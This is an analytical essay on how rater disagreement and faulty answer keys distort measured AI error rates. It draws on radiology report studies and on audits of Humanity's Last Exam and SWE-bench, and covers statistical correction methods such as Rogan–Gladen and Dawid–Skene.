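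Six of the reviewers were senior radiologists and three were trainees. Two seniors and one trainee reviewed each report without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. They could correct a sentence or add a missing one, and had to mark each error as clinically significant or not. They then gave the report a 1 if it had a critical error, a 2 if it had only minor errors and a 3 if it was acceptable as it stood. They were told to ignore style.

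That makes 1,683 reviews of each kind of report, and the main error rates are shares of these reviews. The 4.6% is therefore the rate for an average reviewer, and an error counts even if only one reviewer flagged it.

| Measure | Radiologists | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that needed correcting | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Reports with a sentence that needed correcting | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Reports with an omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
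| Reports with any error | 15.5% | 20.6% |
| Reports with a critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |

Sharma and colleagues call the critical error rates "comparable", although the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006). Omissions account for most of the difference between MAIRA-X and the radiologists. The two look almost equal in the first row because a report that leaves out a finding has no sentence for a reviewer to mark as wrong.

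### Corrections that only one reviewer made

The researchers measured agreement on the three-point scores with Kendall's W, which compares how raters rank the same items and runs from 0 to 1. They got 0.44 and describe it as moderate. That seems generous, because three raters scoring at random would average about 0.33. A W of 0.44 here corresponds to an average rank correlation of only about 0.16 between pairs of raters.

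Radiologists in other studies have also disagreed about severity. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists rated the risk posed by AI chest X-ray reports and chose the same category 55% of the time (kappa 0.30). In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), three raters judged whether wrong answers to radiology questions would do low, moderate or high harm. Pairs of raters agreed 35% of the time, compared with the 34% expected by chance.

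The Mayo reviewers also disagreed about which parts of a report were wrong. Sharma and colleagues report that at least two reviewers agreed on 14.6% of corrections to the radiologists' reports (44 of 302) and 20% of corrections to MAIRA-X's reports (74 of 369). These totals count each corrected sentence or omission once, and reviewers who changed the same sentence in different ways were counted as agreeing.

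| Reviewers who made the correction | Radiologists | MAIRA-X | Extra corrections for MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 302 | 369 | 22% |
| At least two | 44 | 74 | 68% |
| All three | 9 | 9 | 0% |

Depending on the aggregation rule, MAIRA-X's reports needed 22% more corrections than the radiologists', 68% more, or no more at all. The numbers in the last row are too small to mean much. Sharma and colleagues write that majority voting would make MAIRA-X look much better but leave its performance relative to the radiologists about the same. That is true of the absolute gap, which was 5.8 corrections per 100 reports for the average reviewer and 5.3 for a majority, but the proportional gap rose from 22% to 68%.

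When one reviewer corrected something, a given colleague had corrected it too about 17% of the time for the radiologists' reports and 20% for MAIRA-X's. Reviewers may have missed many errors. If every correction was warranted and all errors were equally easy to spot, each reviewer caught only about a fifth of them, and all three missed at least half. Or reviewers may have disagreed about what a report should mention. In one radiologist's report, a reviewer added an old, healed fracture near the shoulder, another added that there was no free air under the diaphragm, and the third changed nothing.

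Some disagreements concerned more serious matters. One MAIRA-X report listed a catheter tip as being in the large vein above the heart. Two reviewers called this a critical error but disagreed about where the tip was, and the third accepted the report.

### The consensus review

Because the reviewers disagreed so much, the three most senior radiologists re-examined every case in which anyone had flagged a critical error and decided by majority vote whether there was one.

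| Critical errors | Radiologists | MAIRA-X | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reviewer | 3.0% | 4.6% | 1.6 points | 1.5 |
| After the consensus review | 1.2% | 3.1% | 1.9 points | 2.6 |

The recheck cut MAIRA-X's critical error rate by a third and the radiologists' by 60%. A hospital estimating how many extra critical errors to expect per 100 reports would get nearly the same answer from either row. But the recheck makes it harder to claim that MAIRA-X's error rate is close to a radiologist's. The new ratio between the two rates is uncertain, since 1.2% corresponds to only about 20 reviews.

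The seniors did not look for critical errors in reports where nobody had flagged one, so their recheck could lower the error rate but not raise it. The same was true of the broadcasters' checks on news answers.

The recheck also gave different results than a majority vote among the original reviewers would have. One radiologist's report described a collapsed lung. One of the three reviewers added a sign that air might be building up under pressure, which is an emergency, while the other two accepted the report unchanged. A majority vote would have rejected this correction, but the senior radiologists confirmed the omission as critical.

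### What shared readers cancel out

The gap in percentage points should hold up well if reviewers raise false alarms equally often on both kinds of report. Suppose their sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are the same for AI and human reports. Subtracting the human version of the earlier equation, which links the reported rate, q, to the true rate, p, from the AI version gives

q(AI) − q(human) = (p(AI) − p(human)) × (Se + Sp − 1)

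The false alarms on sound reports cancel when one reported rate is subtracted from the other. The reported gap is smaller than the true one, because Se + Sp − 1 is less than 1 for imperfect readers, but it has the right sign as long as the readers do better than chance. The ratio is less robust, because false alarms add a similar amount to both rates and pull it towards 1. The recheck fits this pattern well, lowering MAIRA-X's rate by 1.5 points and the radiologists' by 1.8 points.

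A human baseline protects against strict raters and a low severity threshold in much the same way, but only if it comes from the same study. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three chest radiologists rate reports on 478 emergency patients in Seoul, written by five AI models and by the hospital's own radiologists. The raters found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 5.3% of ratings for one of the models, AIRead, and in 13.9% of ratings for the hospital's radiologists. AIRead therefore had far fewer such misses than the radiologists in the same study. Comparing it with Mayo's radiologists, whose 3.0% rate comes from a different study, would make it look worse than radiologists.

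The comparison also depends on which radiologists wrote the reports. Some of the Seoul reports date from a strike by trainee doctors that left senior radiologists with extra work, and Lim and colleagues suspect that this hurt the radiologists' performance. At least one member of Lim's team is affiliated with Soombit.ai, which developed AIRead.

The severity threshold can change the result even when the readers are the same. Google's MedGemma had a significantly higher rate of unacceptable misses than the Seoul radiologists (16.8% against 13.9%). When understandable but clinically significant misses also counted, MedGemma's rate was slightly lower (27.9% against 30.3%), though that difference could be due to chance.

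### Flamingo-CXR in 2023

Sharma and colleagues contrast their 4.6% with a critical error rate of 18% for Flamingo-CXR, an earlier Google system, but acknowledge that the two studies used different X-rays. The human baselines show how much this difference could affect the comparison.

In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) recruited 16 radiologists in India to correct Flamingo-CXR's reports and the original reports by radiologists. Two of the recruits reviewed each report without knowing its source. An error was clinically significant if it could harm the patient or affect a later decision, such as the choice of treatment.

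| Clinically significant errors per report | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-CXR, abnormal X-rays from a US hospital | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Flamingo-CXR, abnormal X-rays from Indian hospitals | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| MAIRA-X, Mayo Clinic | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Between the first row and the last, the AI's errors fell by about 80%, but the radiologists' also fell, by about 70%. Much of the AI's apparent progress may therefore come from easier X-rays, more lenient reviewers or better radiologists at Mayo. The AI still seems to have improved somewhat relative to the radiologists, from nearly three times as many errors to about twice as many.

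The comparison between AI and radiologists also reversed between the US and Indian X-rays, even with the same pool of readers, so the AI was as good as a radiologist in only one of the two settings. Tanno and colleagues note that the US reports are more detailed and follow templates less, which may make them harder to imitate.

The Flamingo-CXR study also tested which report reviewers preferred, and they often disagreed. Reviewers considered the AI report at least as good as the original in 43% of cases from the US hospital. At least one of the two reviewers thought so in over 60% of cases, the figure given in the abstract. An "any rater" rule usually makes an AI system look worse because raters are flagging errors, but here it made the system look better because they were approving reports. The abstract uses the word "preferred" for this figure, although it includes reviewers who thought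 the two reports were equally good.

### When readers recognise the AI

False alarms cancel out only if readers treat AI and radiologist reports alike, and hiding the author's name doesn't guarantee this. In Seoul, the radiologists' reports had a median length of 5 words and MedGemma's had 275, so readers could easily tell them apart. Reports in South Korea are usually brief, and one of the three readers consistently gave MedGemma's long lists low marks for clarity.

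In *Evaluation of GPT-4 for chest X-ray impression generation* (2023), four radiologists tried to distinguish human summaries of X-ray findings from AI ones. Their accuracy was 87% when GPT-4 had worked from the image alone and just over 60% when it had been given text. They gave an average score of 18.1 to summaries they believed to be human and 13.4 to those they believed to be AI. This gap could reflect prejudice, but the radiologists may also have guessed "AI" because a summary was bad. When they mistook a human summary for an AI one, the most common reason they gave was a factual error or inconsistency.

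MAIRA-X was probably harder to recognise because it had learned from Mayo's reports. The researchers had also used GPT-4o to tidy those reports and had replaced very short normal ones with a standard text. This would have made the human and AI reports more alike, but it also means that the "original" reports were not always in the radiologists' own words. AI reports can also become harder to recognise when people edit them. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026), radiologists distinguished human reports from unedited AI ones with 85% accuracy, which fell to 46% after people had edited the AI reports.

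Readers may also have less information than the original radiologist. Tanno's reviewers saw a single frontal image, while the original radiologists could consult earlier scans and the patient's history. The reviewers could therefore count a correct remark about a change since the last X-ray as an error. The Mayo reviewers did see earlier X-rays, which made their comparison fairer in this respect.

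### Errors that no reader can see

If readers overlook some kinds of error more than others, a shared panel will favour whichever side makes more of those errors. Omissions may be easier to overlook than false statements, because a reader has to notice something in the image that the report doesn't mention. MAIRA-X made more omissions than the radiologists, so if readers do miss omissions more often, the true gap is wider than the reported one.

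The patients in Seoul had also had a CT scan on the same day, so Lim and colleagues could check the reports against a more sensitive test. CT showed fluid around the heart in 59 patients. The radiologists and four of the five models reported it in none of them, and MedGemma reported it in three. Chest X-rays often can't show this condition, so a reader with only the X-ray would have had little reason to mark the reports down for missing it.

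CT also found fluid around the lungs in 202 patients. The radiologists' reports mentioned it in 43% of these cases and MedGemma's in 72%. But MedGemma also reported fluid in 25% of the patients who had none, compared with 2.5% for the radiologists.

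## Benchmark answer keys that experts dispute: Humanity's Last Exam

The Seoul radiology team could check its readers against CT scans, but the designers of AI benchmarks usually rely on an answer key. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and software or another model compares each new answer with the key. People write the key and can get it wrong, even though this method seems to leave no room for disagreement about what counts as an error or how serious it is. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses the mark.

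Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, science, engineering and the humanities. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, judged that about 29% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence. The benchmark's own team then reviewed a similar set and estimated the figure at about 18%. If 29% or 18% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that errs on 20% of questions will appear to err on 43% or 34%, respectively.

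### Choosing questions that models fail

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created HLE because leading models were scoring above 90% on older benchmarks. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Scale Labs lists the prizes as $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

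Leading models had to fail a question before it reached a human reviewer. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to review. Expert reviewers selected the best of these but did not have to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the team invited the public to report faults, and it removed or replaced some questions.

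Models can fail a question because it is hard or because its key is wrong, and the filter passes both kinds. Suppose contributors had written a wrong key in 5% of their 70,000 attempts, and no model's answer ever matched a wrong key. All 3,500 of those questions would have passed the filter and made up 27% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. The 5% is invented, and a contributor could submit several versions of one question, but the example shows how a filter can turn a modest error rate into a large one.

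The human review must have removed some faulty questions, since only about a fifth of the 13,000 are in the final exam. But a reviewer who can spot a vague or trivial question in five minutes often needs longer to find a mistake in a specialist's answer. FutureHouse also blames the incentives, which it thinks encouraged trick questions that confused their own writers and reviewers.

### What FutureHouse objected to

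Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, summarises the audit. FutureHouse used its AI agent, Crow, and independent experts to compare the answers to the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images with published research. The research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation. A forum post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, quotes FutureHouse's more exact figure for contradicted answers, 29% ± 3.7 points, and reproduces three of the disputed questions.

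| Question | Answer in the key | FutureHouse's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002? | Oganesson | Scientists have made only five atoms of it, it is probably a solid, and published lists of Earth's noble gases leave it out |
| How long can a single-dose ampule stay in use after opening in a sterile environment? | One hour | The one-hour limit applies to vials, and staff should use an ampule immediately |
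| Which of these foods have people recorded adult snakeflies eating? | Nectar | No good source records it |

The ampule answer looks like a plain factual error, and an independent expert agreed with FutureHouse about it. The oganesson answer depends on whether a few atoms of a synthetic element count as a gas found on Earth. A chemist who answered radon, the rarest noble gas that occurs naturally, would be marked wrong.

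FutureHouse's case against the snakefly answer is weaker. The question is only about what people have recorded, so a single obscure observation would make the key correct, and FutureHouse concedes that one might exist. The studies it cites found snakeflies and their relatives eating other things, which is some evidence against the key but doesn't directly contradict it. Its better argument is that the question breaks the exam's rule that each question have an "objectively correct, univocal answer".

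In *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the news site The Decoder described the 29% as "incorrect or misleading". This is a stronger claim than FutureHouse's, because an answer can conflict with one paper and still be right.

### Accounting for the gap between 29% and 18%

Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. They had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported a disagreement rate of about 18%, compared with 15.4% for the exam as a whole. They argue that these rates are normal for expert-level benchmarks and point out that physicians often disagree about complex cases.

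| | FutureHouse | Benchmark team |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 321 in chemistry and biology, text only | A subset in biology, chemistry and health |
| Judges | An AI agent and independent experts | Experts |
| Reason to reject an answer | Published research directly contradicts it | Experts disagree with it |
| Share rejected | 29% | 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough |

The last row suggests that much of the gap comes from the aggregation rule. When Phan and colleagues let a single dissenting expert reject an answer, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method, their rate rose from 18% to 25%. That closes seven of the 11 points between the two audits. The other four could be due to chance, because they only slightly exceed FutureHouse's margin of error and the 25% has its own margin.

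The remaining differences could also have contributed, but the published figures don't separate their effects. Health questions may be more or less reliable than the rest. An AI agent might raise the rate by flagging a sound answer because it can't find the right paper, or lower it by repeating the key's mistake. FutureHouse notes that AI research tools often arrive at the one-hour answer for ampules, apparently because a misleading slide in an online presentation supports it.

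The severity threshold affects the error rate at least as much as the choice of audit. If answers needed clear support in the literature, those FutureHouse rated "nuanced" would also fail, and its error rate would rise from 29% to about 50%.

Both organisations also had a stake in the result. FutureHouse found the problems while testing its own agent, which looks better if the keys are wrong, and the benchmark team was defending its own exam. Neither figure is strictly the share of wrong keys, because a dissenting expert may be mistaken, especially on questions meant to be extremely hard.

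### The ceiling on scores

The effect of wrong keys on a score is easy to calculate under a simple assumption. Let e be the model's true error rate and w the share of keys that are wrong, and assume that the model never matches a wrong key. The measured error rate is then

measured error = e(1 − w) + w

The model is marked wrong at its true error rate on questions with sound keys and on every question with a faulty key. If its true error rate is 20% and 18 keys in 100 are wrong, it fails 16.4 of the 82 sound questions and all 18 faulty ones, for a measured error rate of 34%. The earlier equation gives the same result for a rater who catches every real error but raises false alarms on a share w of correct answers.

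| True error rate | Measured, 18% of keys wrong | Measured, 29% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 86% |
| 50% | 59% | 65% |
| 20% | 34% | 43% |
| 0% | 18% | 29% |

A perfect model would score 82% if 18% of the answer keys were wrong, and 71% if 29% were. Wrong keys barely affect a weak model's score, because it would have failed most of those questions anyway, but they can account for most of a strong model's apparent errors. If 29% of keys are wrong and a model's true error rate is 20%, its measured error rate is 43%, and questions with wrong keys account for two thirds of that. Wrong keys also make a model's improvement look smaller than it is, as a rater's false alarms do.

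Wrong answer keys shrink the gap between two models' scores but don't change their order, as long as neither model matches those keys. A model can match a wrong key, and gain marks for a wrong answer, if it makes the same mistake as the question's contributor or was trained on the exam's answers.

### Scores after repair in HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger re-examination conducted at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, covers all 2,500 questions, across every subject. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the reasoning given for the answer, while several AI models made eight attempts to solve it. Alibaba's reviewers then decided which questions to accept. If a question seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and Alibaba's reviewers chose between them or combined them.

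The researchers accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs changed only the written reasoning, which has no effect on scores. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could check the results reliably, so some questions are uncertain because of their subject. The 73% of questions that were repaired or left uncertain is therefore not the share with wrong answer keys.

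Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the changes. The table shows seven of those models, and "repaired" covers only questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired, original | Repaired, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
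| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

All seven models gained about 8 to 12 points overall, and their order stayed the same except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were no longer tied. Some gaps narrowed, including Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2, which fell from seven points to five. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

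The two sets of gains also show roughly how many questions had a scoring fault. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions and 10 on the whole set. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the repaired ones make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation gives about 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. These shares are well above the benchmark team's figure of 15.4% for the whole exam, but they include questions with faulty wording as well as those with wrong answers.

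The repaired questions seem easier than the rest. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 got about 40% of the unchanged questions right, compared with 52% of the repaired ones, and Grok got 24% compared with 43%. Gemini did about equally well on both. One would expect this pattern if faulty keys had let easy questions through a filter meant for hard ones.

Models also helped with the checking, which might explain some of the gain, because reviewers who see a model's answer may come to favour it, as with the relabelled summary datasets. Experts made the final decisions, though, and Qwen3-Max, one of Alibaba's own models, gained no more than its rivals.

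Before the repairs, the models matched the key on 8% to 20% of these questions, so the assumption that they never match a faulty key is too strict. Some of the matches were probably legitimate, because the key can still give the right answer to a question with garbled notation. Even so, the real ceiling on HLE scores is probably somewhat higher than the simple formula gives.

Some corrections are open to dispute. One question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently when drafting and checking. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1. Their answer is mathematically correct, but an engineer who had run the test on real hardware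 could reasonably defend the original.

Faulty questions can also make a model look overconfident, because it loses marks for answers it was right to be sure of. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the repaired questions.

### HLE-Diamond and the best models in late 2026

The exam's creators have made corrected versions of their own. They started HLE-Rolling, which they update after release, and later refined the exam into the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its main index.

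| Model | All | Reasoning questions | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |

Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 60%. These scores are far above the 40% that Gemini 3 Pro scored on the original exam, but the questions changed, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise is due to better models. The scoring still depends on the answer key, because another model checks whether each answer is equivalent to the reference answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

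A high score limits how many keys can be wrong. If Claude Opus 5.5 never matched a wrong key, at most 22% of the reasoning keys and 42% of the knowledge keys could be wrong, though the true shares are presumably much lower. But if 15.4% of HLE-Diamond's keys were still wrong, as the team estimated for the full exam, Claude's true error rate would be about 20% instead of 32%.

Artificial Analysis concludes that knowledge questions are harder for the leading models than reasoning questions. That may well be true, but the same pattern would appear if a larger share of the knowledge questions had disputed answer keys. The three questions in the table above that FutureHouse disputed all test knowledge.

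Corrected benchmarks don't always produce higher scores. Artificial Analysis also revised AA-Omniscience, its own test of knowledge and hallucination. It rewrote ambiguous or erroneous questions, but also added new ones and removed old ones that had become too easy. Scores on the test's main index fell by two points on average.

### Software tests as answer keys: SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks have a similar problem. SWE-bench gives a model a description of a fault in a real software project and runs tests on the model's fix. The tests act as the answer key, so a fix that works can still fail if the tests require something else. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems that passed a human review.

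OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any issue that one of them raised. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

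The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. A model could repair the software correctly and still fail because it organised the code differently. Other tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 had trouble with. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Faulty problems are bound to be more common among those o3 struggled with, just as wrong keys are more common among questions that models fail. If no model could solve the 82 and all the other problems were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The audit would have missed the opposite fault, tests so lenient that they accept a bad fix, because o3 would have passed them.

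OpenAI sells models that are ranked on SWE-bench, so it benefits if people blame the tests for its models' failures. But its next audit also found problems with SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. If the broken tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect programmer would score about 70%, lower than on the benchmark that OpenAI had abandoned.

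## Correcting and reporting error rates when raters disagree

Wrong answer keys and careless raters distort an error rate in much the same way. If you know how often the keys or raters are wrong, you can calculate the true error rate from the reported one in three lines of algebra. Finding out how often raters are wrong is harder, and deciding what counts as "wrong" when competent people disagree is harder still.

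### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A rater's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) link the true error rate, p, to the reported rate, q. Rogan and Gladen published the solution for p in 1978, for medical screening tests:

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

q = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The table applies the last line to a rater with a sensitivity of 0.9.

| Specificity | True rate if the rater reports 14% | True rate if the rater reports 45% |
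|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0% | 41% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 47% |

A reported error rate of 14% could come from a flawless system or from one that errs in a ninth of its answers, depending on a difference in specificity that few studies could detect. The same difference hardly matters when the reported rate is 45%. Sensitivity matters more at high rates. If specificity is 0.9, raising sensitivity from 0.8 to 1 lowers the estimated true rate from 50% to 39% when the reported rate is 45%, but only from 6% to 4% when it is 14%. Rater error distorts low rates most in proportion to their size, mainly through false alarms.

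*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of a rapid HIV test taken by 225 pregnant people in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated HIV prevalence to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If none had, the corrected estimate would be almost 6%, and if two had, it would be below zero.

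The variance of the corrected rate shows where this uncertainty comes from:

[q(1 − q)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

In this formula, n is the number of items rated, m is the number of known errors used to estimate sensitivity, and r is the number of known sound items used to estimate specificity. When p is small, the last term in the brackets tends to dominate. In the HIV example, it contributes about four fifths of the variance, and the 95% margin of error runs from zero to about 10%. A developer whose system seldom errs should therefore have experts check many sound answers, not only faulty ones.

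A negative estimate means the reported rate is lower than false alarms alone should have produced, so at least one input is wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an AI judge whose specificity on one dataset was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The formula is also useless if a rater flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge passed every conversation in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction could recover them.

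The formula also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the check as in the main study. This assumption can fail when one detector scores several models. A detector that flags harmless additions as errors will have a lower specificity for a model that makes many of them, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in its summaries. Each model may therefore need its own correction.

Sensitivity and specificity can be defined only after someone has decided which outputs are faulty, so correcting an error rate cannot determine where the severity threshold belongs. The psychiatrists who rated mental-health answers are an extreme case. On clarity about the limits of AI, one would have failed no answers and another almost all of them. If the stricter psychiatrist is the reference, the lenient one has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, and the correction formula divides by zero. If the lenient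 one is the reference, there are no errors from which to estimate sensitivity.

### Checking the passes as well as the flags

The most direct way to estimate a rater's accuracy is to have a better-qualified person judge some of the same items. Suppose a lawyer with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 reads 1,000 chatbot answers, 50 of which are faulty.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
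| Lawyer flags | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Lawyer passes | 5 | 855 | 860 |

If a senior colleague rechecks only the 140 flagged answers and judges them perfectly, the error rate falls from 14% to 4.5%. This kind of check cannot raise the rate, because it skips the answers the lawyer passed. The result is close to the true rate of 5% only because the lawyer missed just five errors. If the lawyer had missed 50, the recheck would still have given 4.5%, but the true rate would have been 9.5%. The broadcasters' checks on news answers and the senior radiologists' review of critical errors had the same limitation.

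The colleague should therefore also read a random sample of the passes, say 200 of the 860. Each sampled answer represents 4.3 passes, so finding one missed error suggests about four among the 860 and a sensitivity of 91%. Without scaling up, the sensitivity would appear to be 45 out of 46, or 98%. If the colleague finds no missed errors, as many as 13 could still plausibly remain among the 860, so the true error rate could be as high as 5.8%.

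The colleague should not see the first lawyer's labels, because Riley and colleagues found that professional translators sometimes accepted planted errors when they were already marked. If no single expert is good enough to serve as the reference, panel members can judge the sampled answers separately and then resolve their disagreements.

Rechecking only the cases where an AI and a human disagree creates a different bias. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 167 datasets used to test AI on eye images. For some datasets labelled by one person, researchers adjudicated only the images on which the AI had disagreed with that person. With a yes-or-no label, this can raise the AI's score but not lower it, because each disagreement already counts against the AI and any errors it shares with the human are never rechecked.

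### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' accuracy without reference labels. Their motivating example was several doctors taking the same patient's history, where nobody knows the true answer.

The method begins with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity by comparing their ratings with those labels, and estimates the error rate as the share of items labeled faulty. It then uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each item is faulty, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It updates the estimates using the new probabilities and repeats the cycle until the numbers stop changing.

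For example, if the three housing lawyers who judged 100 answers for the tenants' charity are equally accurate, the method gives estimates of 68% for their sensitivity, 95% for their specificity and 19% for the true error rate.

| Lawyers who flagged the answer | Answers | Chance that each is faulty | Expected faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 1% | 0.6 |
| One | 15 | 26% | 3.9 |
| Two | 9 | 93% | 8.4 |
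| Three | 6 | Over 99% | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **19** |

The estimate is higher than the 15% from a majority vote because about a quarter of the answers that only one rater flagged are probably faulty.

If the raters differ in accuracy, the model can overrule the majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that works equally well with flags. A fifth of all items are faulty. Two mediocre raters flag an item, with sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.65 and specificities of 0.6 and 0.7. A better rater, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, passes it. The two possibilities have these weights:

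- Faulty: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- Sound: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The chance that the item is faulty is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, despite the two flags.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities in this way assumes that they err independently, given the true label. In practice, everyone misjudges some of the same items. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. If all three lawyers had forgotten that a provision had been repealed, and ten of the 70 unflagged answers relied on it, the table above would be identical. The model's estimate would still be 19%, although the true error rate would be about 29%.

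Labels from three raters alone cannot reveal this problem. Their yes-or-no labels form eight possible patterns, which give seven independent proportions. The model needs all seven to estimate its seven unknowns (the true rate, three sensitivities and three specificities), leaving none to test the assumption. Having an outside expert check a few answers would help more here than a more elaborate model.

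### Is disagreement noise or information?

Dawid and Skene's model gives every item one true label and treats any label that differs from it as a mistake. There is good evidence that many disagreements are mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of statements by whether one statement followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and to explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

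Annotators no longer stood by about 11% of their own explanations for their labels. In one text, an unnamed group had made little effort to convert local people to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. An annotator first accepted that this supported the claim that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them, then rejected their own explanation. Removing the labels that annotators no longer defended raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, but filtering by other annotators' approval was bound to increase agreement.

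Even after that filter, items had 1.28 labels on average, so some disagreements remained after everyone involved had looked again. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that such differences are information that is lost when each item gets a single label. Plank accepts that one true label makes sense for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, but not for whether a comment is toxic. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in a review of research from 2020 to 2025 that describes a "consensus trap" in how people produce labels.

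In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) offer the best argument against simply training raters until they agree. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographical relations as fixed, so they had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital even though the sentence says she "came here to get away from the chaos" there. The rule would produce consistent labels, but many readers would call them wrong. Aroyo and Welty prefer to collect many judgements and keep their distribution, which in their experiments stabilised at about 15 to 20 people per sentence.

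The claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative is too strong. A chatbot that recommends a hundred times the safe dose is wrong however many raters let it pass. A distribution of ratings can also give a careless opinion the same weight as an informed one, and a hospital given that distribution still has to decide whether to use the system.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish some of these cases by dividing label error into item difficulty, the rater's lasting tendencies, and momentary lapses. Momentary lapses show up when a rater judges the same item twice and gives different answers. If two raters each repeat their own answer but differ from each other, they probably have different knowledge or standards, and rating the item again won't reconcile them.

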